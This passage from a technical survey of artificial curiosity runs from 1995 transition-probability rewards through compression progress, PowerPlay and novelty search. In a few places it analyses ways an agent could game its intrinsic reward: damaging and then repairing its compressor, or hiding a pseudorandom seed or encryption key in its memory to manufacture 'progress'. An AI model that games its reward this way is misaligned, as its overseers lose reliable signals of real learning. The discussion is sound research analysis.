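Squared error is a crude measure of prediction in a non-deterministic environment. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, therefore rewarded an agent for how much each observation changed its estimates of the transition probabilities. The agent estimates each probability as the fraction of times that an action in a given state has led to a particular next state. Storck and colleagues tried three measures of change: the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new estimates, the change in their entropy (a measure of uncertainty), and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them.

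Suppose an action has two possible results and the agent has seen each five times. One more observation changes the estimated probabilities from 1/2 and 1/2 to 6/11 and 5/11. The absolute differences add up to 0.09, and the divergence is 0.006 bits. After 100 observations, 50 of each, one more changes the estimates by only 0.01 in total, and the divergence is 0.00007 bits. So a coin flip earns reward at first, while the agent is still learning the odds, but the reward shrinks toward zero. Storck and colleagues state that all three measures shrink in proportion to the number of observations, but the divergence shrinks roughly in proportion to the square of that number.

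This makes the agent seek out randomness, at least for a while. In nine of the ten states in the smaller of the two test worlds, nine actions did nothing and the tenth moved the agent to the next state. In the last state, every action sent the agent to a random state. The agent learned to go straight to that state because it had probabilities to estimate there. It earned nothing for learning the predictable moves, because the formulas give no reward for the first trial of an action, and if the result is always the same, the estimate never changes after that.

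The curious agents did much worse than random exploration at first. After 1,024 trials, the total divergence between estimated and true probabilities was over 65 for the curious agents and about 3 for random exploration. By trial 16,384 the curious agents were ahead, and after 262,144 trials their divergence was 0.35, compared with 1.07 for random exploration. In a larger world with 100 states and 100 actions, Storck and colleagues measured how long the agent's model took to capture nearly all of the true uncertainty in the environment. The curious agent took 26 million steps and random exploration took 1.6 billion, about 60 times as many.

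Schmidhuber later described the 1995 reward as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the published tables cover the other two measures. The tables for the larger world cover only the entropy measure. The only task for all three agents that year was to learn the probabilities. In a related student project, Storck found that curiosity helped an agent earn external reward in one environment but slowed it down in another.

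### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, 2007

These early systems operated in artificial worlds with a fixed list of states. A robot's sensors almost never give exactly the same readings twice, so a robot cannot keep a count or an error estimate for every situation.

Some roboticists used prediction error anyway. In *An Emergent Framework for Self-Motivation in Developmental Robotics*, Marshall, Blank and Meeden simulated a robot that turned on the spot while another robot moved around it. It earned a reward when the part of the camera image it had failed to predict moved closer to the centre of its view, and a penalty when that part moved away. The robot was meant to learn to follow the other one without being rewarded directly for following. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) group this design with those that maximise error,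 although it rewards the position of the error rather than its size. They warn that a real robot rewarded for error might keep running into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce.

A robot rewarded for the drop from its earlier errors to its recent ones can earn reward without learning, which Schmidhuber's same-data rule is meant to prevent. If its average error is 0.8 when it grips objects and 0.1 when it watches a light, it would earn 0.7 just for switching from gripping to watching. Oudeyer and colleagues concluded that a robot should measure progress separately for each kind of activity, and that it must work out the kinds for itself.

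Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, stores each experience as a list of numbers: the sensor readings, the action, and the readings that followed. At first all experiences belong to one region. When a region holds too many, about 250 in the simulated experiment, the algorithm splits it in two at a cut-off value for one of the sensor or action numbers. It chooses the number and the cut-off that make the outcomes within each part as similar as possible. The new regions later split in the same way.

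Each region has its own predictor and its own record of errors. In these experiments the predictor simply found the most similar past experience in the region and predicted the same outcome. The algorithm then calculates

learning progress in a region = average error 15 experiences ago − average error now

where each average covers about 25 recent errors, to smooth out chance variation. The experiences counted are those in that region, however long ago they happened. A region where the average error has dropped from 0.20 to 0.12 scores 0.08. A region of pure noise, with an average error of 0.25 both times, scores 0.

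To choose an action, the robot generates a list of candidates, finds the region each would fall into, and picks the candidate whose region has the highest score. Some of the time, typically 35%, it acts at random, which lets it detect when a neglected region has become learnable.

### The robot experiments

The first test simulated a two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy. The robot could set the speed of each wheel and the pitch of a sound. Its only sensor measured the distance to the toy, and the robot tried to predict this distance. Sounds in one range of pitch made the toy move at random. Sounds in a second range made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. In the remaining range the toy stood still and the distance depended on how the robot moved its wheels, so it was predictable but harder to learn than in the second range.

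The robot started without this information and acted at random for the first 250 steps. Its first split separated the sounds that made the toy jump from nearly all the rest. It then spent most of its time making the toy jump. Once it could predict the result well, it switched to sounds that held the toy still, and it practised using its wheels. It largely avoided the sounds that made the toy move at random.

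Over 100 runs, the robot learned the harder range about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random, and ended with slightly lower error. It also beat a version that used the same regions but chose the action with the largest expected error. The random robot was ahead early on, because about a third of its sounds fell in the harder range while the curious robot was still focused on the easy one.

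For the second test, Oudeyer and colleagues put a Sony AIBO robot dog, which could not walk, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. Each action set up to five numbers: the two angles of the head, the strength and angle of a leg swipe, and the depth of a crouching bite. Three sensors detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in the robot's mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. Bashing the toy registered only if the robot was looking at it, so random actions rarely had any effect. Each action lasted about a second, after which the toys came to rest.

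In the run that the paper describes in detail, the robot went through these stages:

1. It did a bit of everything, at random.
2. It stopped biting and bashing and only moved its head.
3. It bit in all directions, mostly at nothing.
4. It bashed in all directions, also mostly at nothing.
5. It looked around one of the toys, learning how the toy came in and out of view.
6. It bit the toy that could be bitten, often successfully.
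7. It bashed the toy that could be bashed, often successfully.

A run took several hours, so Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, trained a simulation on them, and ran the algorithm in it 200 times. In every run the robot had a period of regularly biting the right toy, and in 78% it had a period of regularly bashing the other. Only 34% of the runs matched the researchers' full scenario, in which the robot first focused on looking, then progressed from aimless to well-aimed attempts at both biting and bashing. Biting usually came before bashing, which fits the fact that the robot had to explore three settings to bite and four to bash.

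No one programmed the robot to bite or bash toys, so the play-mat experiment shows that a learning-progress reward can produce an orderly sequence of skills. It is weaker evidence that the reward was necessary, because Oudeyer and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with a different reward. The designers also did much to make the order possible by supplying ready-made movements, putting easily recognised tags on the toys, and choosing three sensors that responded to exactly the things that mattered.

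### The dispute over priority

Oudeyer and colleagues credited Schmidhuber's 1991 system with measuring progress between similar situations, but objected that he had tested it only in a grid world, where two situations were either identical or different. He had suggested that a neural network might carry its error estimates over to new situations, but they thought it could generalise too far. They also argued that comparing errors just before and just after a single experience works only for a slow learner and is sensitive to chance. They wrote that early researchers had studied only whether curiosity speeds up learning and had not looked for stages of development.

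In 2010 Schmidhuber replied that even the name resembled his own "adaptive curiosity" of 1991, which already steered agents away from both the fully predictable and the unpredictable. He considered the newer algorithm less general because it looks only one step ahead, so it chooses a small reward now over any number of large rewards later. He argued that chance variation was no problem for the 1991 system because random changes cancel out. He added that his work between 1997 and 2002 had also shown stages of development.

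Schmidhuber has the better claim to the principle, since his 1991 paper proposes rewarding expected improvement. In 2005 he wrote that Kaplan and Oudeyer had first used prediction errors and only recently switched to improvements. This is less convincing, because the 2004 paper he cites for it is called *Maximizing Learning Progress*.

Both sides are partly right about chance variation. The slow confidence network averages out noise, but a fast learner tested on the observation it has just learned from would show false progress, as happens with the random lamp. Oudeyer and colleagues chose the one-step limit as a simplification so that they could study the progress measure by itself, and they noted that any reinforcement learning method could use the measure. They added a way to find kinds of activity in continuous data, and evidence from a physical robot.

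The two sides also disagreed about how to classify curiosity. Oudeyer and Kaplan distinguish rewards based on knowledge, which compare predictions with events, from rewards based on competence, which compare an agent's goals with what it achieves. They add a class for patterns among the current sensor signals, such as two signals changing together. Schmidhuber argues that these are mostly special cases of improving a predictor, because testing whether an action reached its goal means comparing a predicted outcome with the actual one. But an agent can predict an outcome accurately without being able to achieve its goal. For example, a robot that correctly predicts it will drop the ball every time has nothing left to learn about the outcome, even though it cannot catch the ball.

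### A fixed learning rule

People wrote the learning rules and reward formulas for all these systems, and neither changed during a run. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity added new regions and predictors as it ran, but always used the same splitting rule. In the 1991 design, one network learned about the effects of another network's learning, and Schmidhuber remarked that it therefore learned how to learn "in a very limited sense". It could predict what the learning rule would do but, unlike the success-story system, could not alter the rule.

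These systems found novelty mostly in their sensor data, such as numbered states, the distance to a toy, or a signal that something was in the robot's mouth. The 1991 paper also suggests a reward based on changes inside the system: a prediction of how much the world model's weights will change.

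## Rewarding discoveries in a system's own computations, 1997–2013

In 1997 Schmidhuber gave a curiosity reward to a system that could rewrite itself. One part of the system earned reward by surprising another part, either about the outside world or about the system's own calculations. Between 2006 and 2010 he developed a more general theory, in which a system earns reward for finding shorter descriptions of its experience. PowerPlay, introduced in 2011, invents tasks and changes itself until it can solve them.

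### Two modules that bet against each other

The world model in Schmidhuber's 1990 system had to predict every detail of its next input, such as every pixel of an image. Often the details are unpredictable but a summary of them is not. Nobody can predict a single pixel on a screen of random noise, for example, but the screen's average brightness hardly changes. *Artificial curiosity based on discovering novel algorithmic predictability through coevolution* (Schmidhuber, 1999) describes an agent that can choose which aspects of events to predict. It builds programs that turn events into "internal representations", such as an average, and other programs that predict one representation from earlier ones. Both kinds can ignore whatever is random.

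The agent consists of two modules with equal abilities, which Schmidhuber calls the left brain and the right brain. Both build programs in a general-purpose programming language. The programs involve chance and can modify themselves. Each module learns by the success-story algorithm, which undoes self-modifications that fail to raise the rate of reward. One round of the game has five steps:

1. A module suggests an experiment, which is a program to run, and predicts something about its result.
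2. The other module either rejects the bet or accepts it by making the opposite prediction.
3. If it accepts, the system runs the program and checks the result.
4. The module that was right gains 1 unit of reward, and the module that was wrong loses 1.
5. The loser learns from the result. The simplest way to arrange this is to copy the winner onto the loser.

*Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022) gives an example of a question the modules could bet on: if a certain program runs until it executes a special interrupt instruction, will storage cell 15 contain the number 5? The question needn't involve the outside world, because the system treats the memory that holds its programs' intermediate results as part of its environment. A calculation that writes to this memory is therefore an experiment, just as pushing an object is. A module might find that some loop always leaves an even number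 in cell 15, and win a bet on it without a sensor reading.

The payments determine which experiments are worth running. Suppose a module thinks it has a probability p of being right. Then

expected reward = p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1

A module betting on a fair coin flip has a 0.5 chance of being right, so its expected reward is zero. Because the success-story algorithm evaluates modules by reward per unit of time, a module that could win other bets does worse by spending time on coin flips. If both modules have already learned the answer, they make the same prediction and there is no bet. Both expect to gain only when they disagree and each estimates that it is more likely to be right than wrong. If each puts its own chance of being right at 0.9, each expects to gain 0.8, although one of them is wrong. Once the loser has learned the answer, the two agree, and the winner has to find a new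 question to earn more reward.

Novelty here means novelty to the opponent, which prevents a module from earning reward by damaging its own predictions and then repairing them. The damaged module would lose bets, and its opponent would collect the reward. The two modules cannot raise their combined reward, because each module's gain is the other's equal loss. But the game requires the modules to keep disagreeing. If the system copies the winner onto the loser, both start the next round with the same predictions, and new disagreements presumably have to come from the random element in their programs.

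Schmidhuber tested the system in simulations with and without external reward. He tracked its behaviour through several stages by plotting how often it took each kind of action. It built more complicated programs from simpler ones, and because some instructions started the learning process, it could also learn when learning was worth the time. In one simulation the bets helped the agent earn external reward faster, which is evidence that such surprises can help with an outside task but doesn't show how often they will. Schmidhuber thought many of the ingredients were right but that future versions should probably replace the success-story algorithm with a more powerful learning method.

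### Compression progress

The theory of compression progress drops the opponent and compares the system with its own earlier self. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives four rules for building such an agent. It should store everything it observes and does, keep looking for shorter descriptions of the stored history, receive a reward equal to the number of bits each improvement saves, and choose actions that lead to more of this reward. In symbols, if C(p, h) is the number of bits needed to describe the history h with the program p, then

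reward = C(old program, history so far) − C(new program, history so far)

C counts both the program and the corrections for its errors. Suppose an agent has made 1,024 yes-or-no observations, and a program of 100 bits predicts all but 60 of them. Correcting an error means recording its position, which takes 10 bits because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The full description therefore takes 100 + 600 = 700 bits. If the agent then finds a program of 150 bits that makes only 20 errors, the description shrinks to 150 + 200 = 350 bits, and the reward is the 350 bits saved. A program that contained the whole history would make no errors, but it would be over 1,000 bits long, so memorising would lengthen the description.

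Schmidhuber defines the "beauty" of data to a particular observer as how well that observer can compress them, and their "interestingness" as how fast that compression is improving. Beautiful data are therefore interesting only while the observer is still learning what makes them simple. He gives the example of Newton's law of gravity, a short program that compresses many observations of falling objects. Einstein's general relativity compresses them further by explaining many of the remaining deviations. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large improvement in compression a discovery.

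An agent can also earn this reward by finding a better description of data it already has, so compression progress, like the betting system, can reward pure thought.

The formula gives no lasting reward for the dark room or the white noise in Schmidhuber's earlier example. Once the agent can predict the dark room, no new program shortens the room's description much further, and a new program needs as many bits as the old one to describe white noise. Schmidhuber contrasts this with a 2010 proposal by Friston and colleagues, in which agents act to reduce "free energy". Under simple assumptions, free energy is just prediction error, so such an agent would seem to do best by staying in the dark, an objection that Friston and colleagues anticipated.

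The agent needs to measure progress on its whole history. Suppose its neural network learns to compress 1,000 bits of data from room A to 200 bits. The agent then moves to room B, where the network learns to compress 1,000 bits to 200 but forgets so much about room A that the old data need 1,000 bits again. If the agent measured progress only on the room it was in, it would count 800 bits of progress, and it could alternate between the rooms forever, gaining another 800 each time it relearned one. Measured on both rooms, the 800 bits gained cancel the 800 lost. The agent could still exploit this measure by scrambling its compressor before new data arrived and restoring it afterwards, because it would gain more from the repair than it had lost through the damage.

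Testing on the whole history is also slow, since each test takes longer as the history grows. Schmidhuber suggests testing only occasionally, for example during "sleep", but then the reward may arrive long after the action that produced it, which makes learning harder. All his implementations up to 2010 tested only part of the history. He was less worried about storage. A human life lasts about 3 billion seconds, and by his estimate half the brain's capacity could hold roughly 100,000 bits per second of life, similar to a film of reasonable quality, or about 37 terabytes in total.

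None of this specifies how to find better programs. Schmidhuber argued that, in theory, one could give a Gödel machine the goal of maximising compression progress. It would then rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite would lead to more discoveries. This self-modifying system would have curiosity as its only purpose, but finding proofs would be as difficult for it as for any other Gödel machine.

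Schmidhuber also compared the theory with Lenat's program Eurisko, whose built-in standard for what was interesting became less suitable as the program created new concepts. Under compression progress, what counts as interesting changes automatically as the agent learns. But a standard based only on compression gives no basis for preferring one subject to another.

### The hidden-seed objection

In 2009 Steve Rayhawk described a way to earn compression progress from worthless data, and Looks (2010) set out the argument in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*. The argument uses a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a longer sequence of bits that looks random. Anyone with the seed can reproduce the sequence exactly. An agent with limited computing power and no seed cannot distinguish a good generator's output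 from noise.

Suppose the seed is n bits long and the sequence 2n bits. The agent sees the sequence first and cannot compress it, so it stores all 2n bits. Then it reads the seed and replaces the stored sequence with the seed and the generator's code, which together take n bits plus a small constant. With n = 1,000, the description shrinks from 2,000 bits to slightly more than 1,000, for a reward of about 1,000. (If the observed seed also counts as part of the history, the reward is nearer 2,000, because the old program would need 3,000 bits to store both the seed and the sequence.) The agent can get unlimited reward by using longer seeds, though hardly anyone would call the result interesting.

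Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made a similar objection in 2009 using encryption. A machine could encrypt a long, regular message, such as a million zeros, with a 256-bit key and show the agent the result, which would look like a million random bits. Once the machine reveals the key, the agent can describe the bits as "a million zeros, encrypted this way" and earn a reward of nearly a million bits, even though the message contained nothing. The machine can repeat this with a new key.

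The formula works as designed in both cases, since the agent has found a shorter description. The objections are to the claim that such progress is what makes science, art or jokes worthwhile. They are more serious for an agent that chooses its own actions, because producing coded data is much easier than discovering a law of nature. The agent would have to keep the seed or key out of its records until later, which a system that can edit its memory might be able to do. The betting system should be harder to exploit in this way. A module that knew the seed could win every bet on the sequence, but its opponent would lose each time and could learn to reject such bets.

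Looks argues that the seed trick fails under some measures of cost. The table shows the costs in bits for n = 1,000, excluding the generator's code, which adds little.

| How the agent counts cost | Before reading the seed | After reading it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot search for the seed | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Running time is free | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Running time counts logarithmically, by Looks's estimate | 1,010 | 1,000 | 10 |
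| Running time counts logarithmically, including the stored bits | 2,010 | 1,010 | 1,000 |

If a measure counts only length and not running time, the agent does not need to see the seed. It can store roughly the first 1,000 bits of the sequence and a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces them. That seed then generates the rest of the sequence. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seeds to try, about 10³⁰¹, but the search time does not count, so reading the seed later barely shortens what the agent has to store.

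Looks also considers measures that add the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. Trying 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seeds at about 1,000 steps each adds about 1,010 bits, so Looks puts the total before reading the seed at 1,010 bits and the reward at only 10. This estimate appears to leave out the 1,000 stored bits needed to recognise the right seed. Including them brings the total to 2,010 bits, no better than storing the whole sequence, and reading the seed then saves about 1,000 bits. The objection therefore also applies to Schmidhuber's own measure for agents with limited time, in which halving the running time is worth as much as saving one bit.

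Looks acknowledges that the theory is meant for agents that cannot search through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seeds. As an alternative, Looks suggests weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, so that an agent would be rewarded for progress on books or pictures of faces but not on pseudorandom sequences. Looks considers this less elegant but perhaps more practical. It would stop the trick if the weights were right, but someone would have to choose them, so the reward would depend partly on an outside judgement of what matters, as Eurisko's did.

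### PowerPlay

The betting system had no protection against forgetting. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, made such protection a condition of every change. PowerPlay consists of a problem solver, such as a neural network, a growing list of tasks it can solve, and a search procedure that tries out short programs. Each of these programs has to do three things:

1. It invents a task, which consists of an input and a procedure for checking whether the solver has succeeded.
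2. It modifies the current solver.
3. It demonstrates that the old solver fails at the new task, and that the modified one solves both the new task and every task already on the list.

PowerPlay accepts the first program that solves a new task and still solves the old ones, saves the new task and solver, and starts again. In its basic form it calculates no intrinsic reward. The new task may also be to solve an old one with less time or memory, so PowerPlay can either learn new skills or simplify those it has.

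The search favours programs that are short and quick. In the first experiments, an L-bit program could run for up to 2^(m − L) steps at stage m. At stage 10, a 3-bit program would get 128 steps and an 8-bit program would get 4. If nothing succeeded, the next stage doubled these limits. The "simplest" new task is therefore the one the search can invent, solve and check soonest.

Checking could become slow as the list of tasks grows. PowerPlay avoids much of this checking by recording which parts of the solver each task uses. If a modification changes three connections in a network, and each is used by ten old tasks, PowerPlay has to retest at most 30 tasks, even if the list contains thousands. Modifications that affect few old tasks are quicker to check, so the search tends to find them first. If the outside world might have changed since a task was solved, PowerPlay can replay the recorded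 inputs and check that the new solver responds with the same actions.

Schmidhuber expected novel tasks to become harder to find over time. The system could at first invent trivial tasks and use a spare part of the solver for each, but he argued that a solver of limited size would eventually run out of spare parts. It would then have to reuse the parts it had, and many easy tasks would become solvable without practice, so they would no longer count as new.

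The candidate programs can read and run the solver's code, so a solver that has become good at solving problems could in principle help design its next version. The search can also learn to favour programs that resemble earlier successes. People still write the three conditions that every change must meet, and PowerPlay does not alter them. A variant relaxes the third condition to let the solver lose some abilities as long as its overall performance across all tasks improves by a minimum amount.

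Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), in *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*, tested the method on two kinds of task. In the first experiment, a small neural network labelled points in a square as 0 or 1. The system invented each task by choosing a point and requiring the opposite of the network's current label. It spent about half its search time making the network's weights smaller, which counted as simplification. At first the network separated the two labels with a straight line. As it learned more points, the boundary became more curved, because no straight line could fit them all. The labels were arbitrary, though, and learning them was of no use for anything else.

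The second experiment used a recurrent network with 1,120 connections. The network received input from a photograph of the city of Lugano through a movable window of 81 by 81 pixels, sharper in the middle than at the edges. It could move the window up, down, left or right, and end a run by activating a "halt" neuron. Each task began with a set of numbers as input. The network could make any window movements, but it had to halt with certain internal neurons in a particular state.

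The goal was an internal state of the network, which the system did not choose in advance. The system looked for an input for which the old network failed to halt within a time limit, changed a few weights at random until the network halted, and recorded the resulting internal state as the correct answer. In effect, a new skill was the ability to finish a run that the network previously could not, while still giving the recorded answer to every earlier task.

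In eight hours on an ordinary PC, the system solved 340 tasks that it had generated itself, of which 67 were new skills and 273 were simplifications. Each attempt at a new skill changed a random number of weights, from one to fifteen, but successful attempts changed only 2.9 on average. A typical task used about 600 of the network's connections, so each new skill relied almost entirely on unchanged weights. The network also came to use different connections for different tasks, as Srivastava and colleagues had expected because retesting takes time.

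Solutions to old tasks generally became faster and involved fewer movements of the window. Srivastava and colleagues interpret the reduced movement as a sign that the network was building an internal picture of its surroundings. But the system rewarded economy and checked only the final internal state, so a simpler possible explanation is that the network just found shorter routes to that state that depended less on the photograph.

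A noisy environment could also supply PowerPlay with many new tasks that differ only by chance. Srivastava and colleagues write that the system can handle noisy inputs but must treat a noisy version of an old task as new, because it generally cannot distinguish noise from other differences. They expect the solver to generalise across such variations eventually. The photograph never changed, so the experiment did not test this.

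Neither experiment included an external task. Srivastava and colleagues hoped that a network which had practised on its own tasks would learn users' tasks faster, but left testing this for later work. Schmidhuber had already conceded that practising on self-invented tasks would not help with some external tasks and could even slow the search for a solution. He also pointed out that PowerPlay is greedy. It always takes the easiest improvement available, so a long series of easy tasks can delay learning a hard one.

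Schmidhuber advised against running a general version of PowerPlay on the internet or giving it control of physical devices. Its behaviour would keep changing in ways that were hard to predict, and its drive to solve ever more problems might conflict with what people wanted. The system in the experiments was far too limited to pose such a risk.

### Can past progress predict future progress?

Compression progress rewards learning after it has happened. PowerPlay likewise has to find and test a change to determine whether it is any good. A system with many possible experiments would save effort if it could predict which were promising. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) asked whether earlier progress on some data indicates that more will follow, in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*.

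They consider the shortest description of a piece of data that can be found with a given amount of computation. As the computation increases, the description stays the same length for a while and then suddenly becomes shorter when a new regularity comes within reach. The question is whether a system that has seen this curve up to some point can predict another drop. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the main clue is how long ago the last drop occurred. For two of the three kinds of data they consider,

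probability of another drop ≈ 2^−(effort since the last drop)

where they measure effort on a special scale. After 10 units without progress, the chance is about one in a thousand, and after 20 about one in a million, although the formula leaves out a factor that can grow with the length of the data. The number and size of earlier drops make little difference. This contrasts with many practical curiosity systems, which favour activities where recent progress has been large.

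The expected progress depends on whether the data were typed at random or produced by a randomly typed program. Data from a random program are more likely to have a hidden structure. Suppose the current description is 200 bits long and the search has reached 100 on the scale of effort. If the search then finds a shorter description, the expected saving is about 2 bits for randomly typed data and about 50 bits for the output of a random program. Finding one is also about 99 times as likely for the program's output, so the expected progress is about 2,475 times as large.

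The third case also assumes that data which take a long time to compute are unlikely. The theory then predicts practically no further progress, because any shorter description would probably have been found already.

Level k on the scale of effort stands for the largest number of steps that any program of k bits can run before halting. This number grows faster than any computable function, so no real computer could follow the scale very far. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ran experiments with ordinary running times. They ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems: about 120 million sets of rules for rewriting strings, 34 million starting patterns for a row of interacting cells, and 2.3 billion programs in a minimal programming language called Brainfuck. Each could run for up to 100,000 steps. When several programs produced the same output, the researchers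 recorded how the shortest one found so far changed with running time.

In all three systems, the more time had passed since the last progress, the less progress remained on average. Outputs of random programs again allowed more progress than randomly typed data. The third case was less hopeless than in the theory, especially for the row of cells, where every program needs a fairly long time to produce any output.

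These results support the rule of thumb that one should keep working on whatever most recently yielded a discovery. The evidence so far comes from very short programs, and no learning agent used the rule in these experiments. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that the rule is too pessimistic for subjects such as biology or the weather, where each discovery tends to reveal further puzzles and a long record of progress may be a good sign even after a pause.

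The rule also does not exclude worthless discoveries. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider an object most interesting when it lets a system find a shorter description of what it already knows. Rayhawk's seed meets this standard because it provides a shorter description of the sequence it generated.

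## Evolutionary search that selects for novelty, 2008–2024

Most of the systems described so far have a single learner that earns reward for what it observes, calculates or learns. Researchers in evolutionary computing sought novelty with programs that breed new candidates from those that score best, as the genetic algorithm in Schmidhuber's 1986 project did. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) proposed scoring each candidate, such as a neural network that controls a robot, only by how differently it behaves from the others. The candidate needs no world model and may learn nothing while it runs.

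### Novelty search

Evolutionary algorithms normally select for fitness, which measures how close a candidate comes to a goal. This can fail when the way to the goal first leads away from it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, which a person can escape only by first pushing the fingers further in. They call problems of this kind deceptive, and their remedy is to stop measuring fitness. Their algorithm, novelty search, repeats these steps:

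1. Run each new candidate and describe its behaviour in numbers, such as the coordinates of the place where a robot stopped.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past candidates that were very novel when they first appeared.
3. Score the candidate by its average distance from those k neighbours.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
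5. Breed the next candidates from those with the highest scores.

In symbols, if n₁ to nₖ are the nearest neighbours of candidate x,

novelty of x = [distance(x, n₁) + … + distance(x, nₖ)] ÷ k

The program checks whether a candidate has reached the goal only so that it knows when to stop.

Suppose that k = 2 and three robots finish 1, 2 and 6 metres from the goal, all in the same direction.

| Robot | Distance from goal | Novelty with an empty archive | Novelty if the archive holds robots that finished at 6 m and 7 m |
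|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 m | (1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3 | (1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3 |
| B | 2 m | (1 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2.5 | (1 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2.5 |
| C | 6 m | (4 + 5) ÷ 2 = 4.5 | (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5 |

A search for fitness would select A in both cases. Novelty search selects C when the archive is empty, even though C finished farthest from the goal. If earlier robots have already finished near C, it selects A. The archive makes the search less likely to return to places that earlier robots have reached.

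### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on a simulated robot in two mazes with dead ends that led close to the goal. The robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. Its controller was a neural network evolved by NEAT, an existing algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. One version scored each robot by how close it finished to the goal, and another by how far it finished from where other robots had finished, using squared distances. A third version selected robots at random. All other settings were the same, and each version ran 40 times in each maze, testing up to 250,000 robots per run.

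In the easier maze, novelty search and the goal-directed version both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed an average of 18,274 tests, compared with 56,334 for the goal-directed version. Random selection succeeded in 21 runs. In the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. The goal-directed version succeeded in 3, no better than random selection, which succeeded in 4.

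*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), by another team, found a similar pattern. In its most deceptive maze, goal-directed search failed in all 100 runs and novelty search succeeded in 48. Surprise search, which favours behaviour that differs from a prediction based on earlier generations, succeeded in 67.

Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. For novelty search, they described the robot's behaviour by its position at each second. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance. The best single walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, about twice the 6.8 metres covered by the best one selected for distance.

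Their explanation is that a goal-directed score often fails to reward the "stepping stones" to a solution. A robot that swings its legs rhythmically but falls over gets a low score for distance, even though walking requires rhythm. Novelty search keeps that robot if it falls in a new way. Once the search has tried the simple ways of falling, a robot has to stay up for a while to do anything new.

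Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search differs from exhaustive search because physics and walls limit what a robot can do, and many different networks produce the same behaviour, so there are far fewer behaviours to try than networks. NEAT also tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones, because it starts with small networks. In the easier maze, the successful networks averaged about 25 connections with novelty search and about 67 with the goal-directed version.

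*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) goes further and suggests that, for most ambitious objectives, rewarding progress toward the objective does not reveal how to reach it. The experiments support a narrower claim, because Lehman and Stanley chose both tasks expecting them to be deceptive. They also warn against concluding that novelty search is simply "better" than searching for a goal.

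### Where novelty search fails

Novelty search did badly when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the harder maze's outer walls. Robots could then wander into the empty space outside, where every slightly different stopping place counted as new. Only 5 of 100 runs reached the goal, compared with 2 for the goal-directed version.

The number of measurements used to describe a behaviour mattered less. In the walled maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded a robot's position 200 times per run instead of once, which gave each behaviour 400 coordinates, and novelty search did about as well as before. The greater danger seems to be a space where a candidate can differ without learning anything useful. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) nevertheless lists very large behaviour spaces as a known weakness of the method.

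The success of novelty search depends heavily on how it describes behavior. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the harder maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots in different parts of the maze can be equally far from the goal, so the program treated a new route as a repeat of an old dead end. Describing location very coarsely did less harm. When they divided the maze into 16 squares and counted robots in the same square as identical, the search still found the goal but took about three times as long.

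The goal has some influence on the search because the people who set it up knew that the robot had to reach a certain place, and so described its behaviour by location. If they had described it by average speed, for example, the search would not have particularly rewarded exploring the maze. Novelty search also doesn't select for improvements to a solution after finding it, so Lehman and Stanley suggest refining its best results with an ordinary goal-directed search.

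### Keeping the best of each kind

Clune (2019) argues in *AI-GAs* that selecting for novelty alone leaves out an important part of natural evolution, competition within each niche. Faster cheetahs replace slower ones, for example, but they do not compete with bacteria on speed. Adding a performance score to a novelty score tends to produce only a few variations of one kind of solution. "Quality diversity" algorithms instead search for many kinds of solution and try to make each as good as possible.

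The best-known of these is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune described in 2015. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height and weight. The algorithm divides the range of each feature into intervals, which creates a grid of cells, one for tall light robots, one for short heavy robots, and so on. It fills some cells with random designs and then repeats a simple loop:

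1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a modified copy of its design.
2. Test the copy to find its performance and which cell it belongs in.
3. Store the copy if that cell is empty or if it performs better than the design already there.

If a cell for tall light robots holds one that moves at 2 metres per second, a new tall light robot must be faster than that to replace it. A short heavy robot that moves at 0.1 metres per second can still enter the archive if its cell is empty. So novelty is enough to fill an empty cell, but after that only performance counts. The algorithm also avoids novelty search's distance calculations because it only has to look up one cell.

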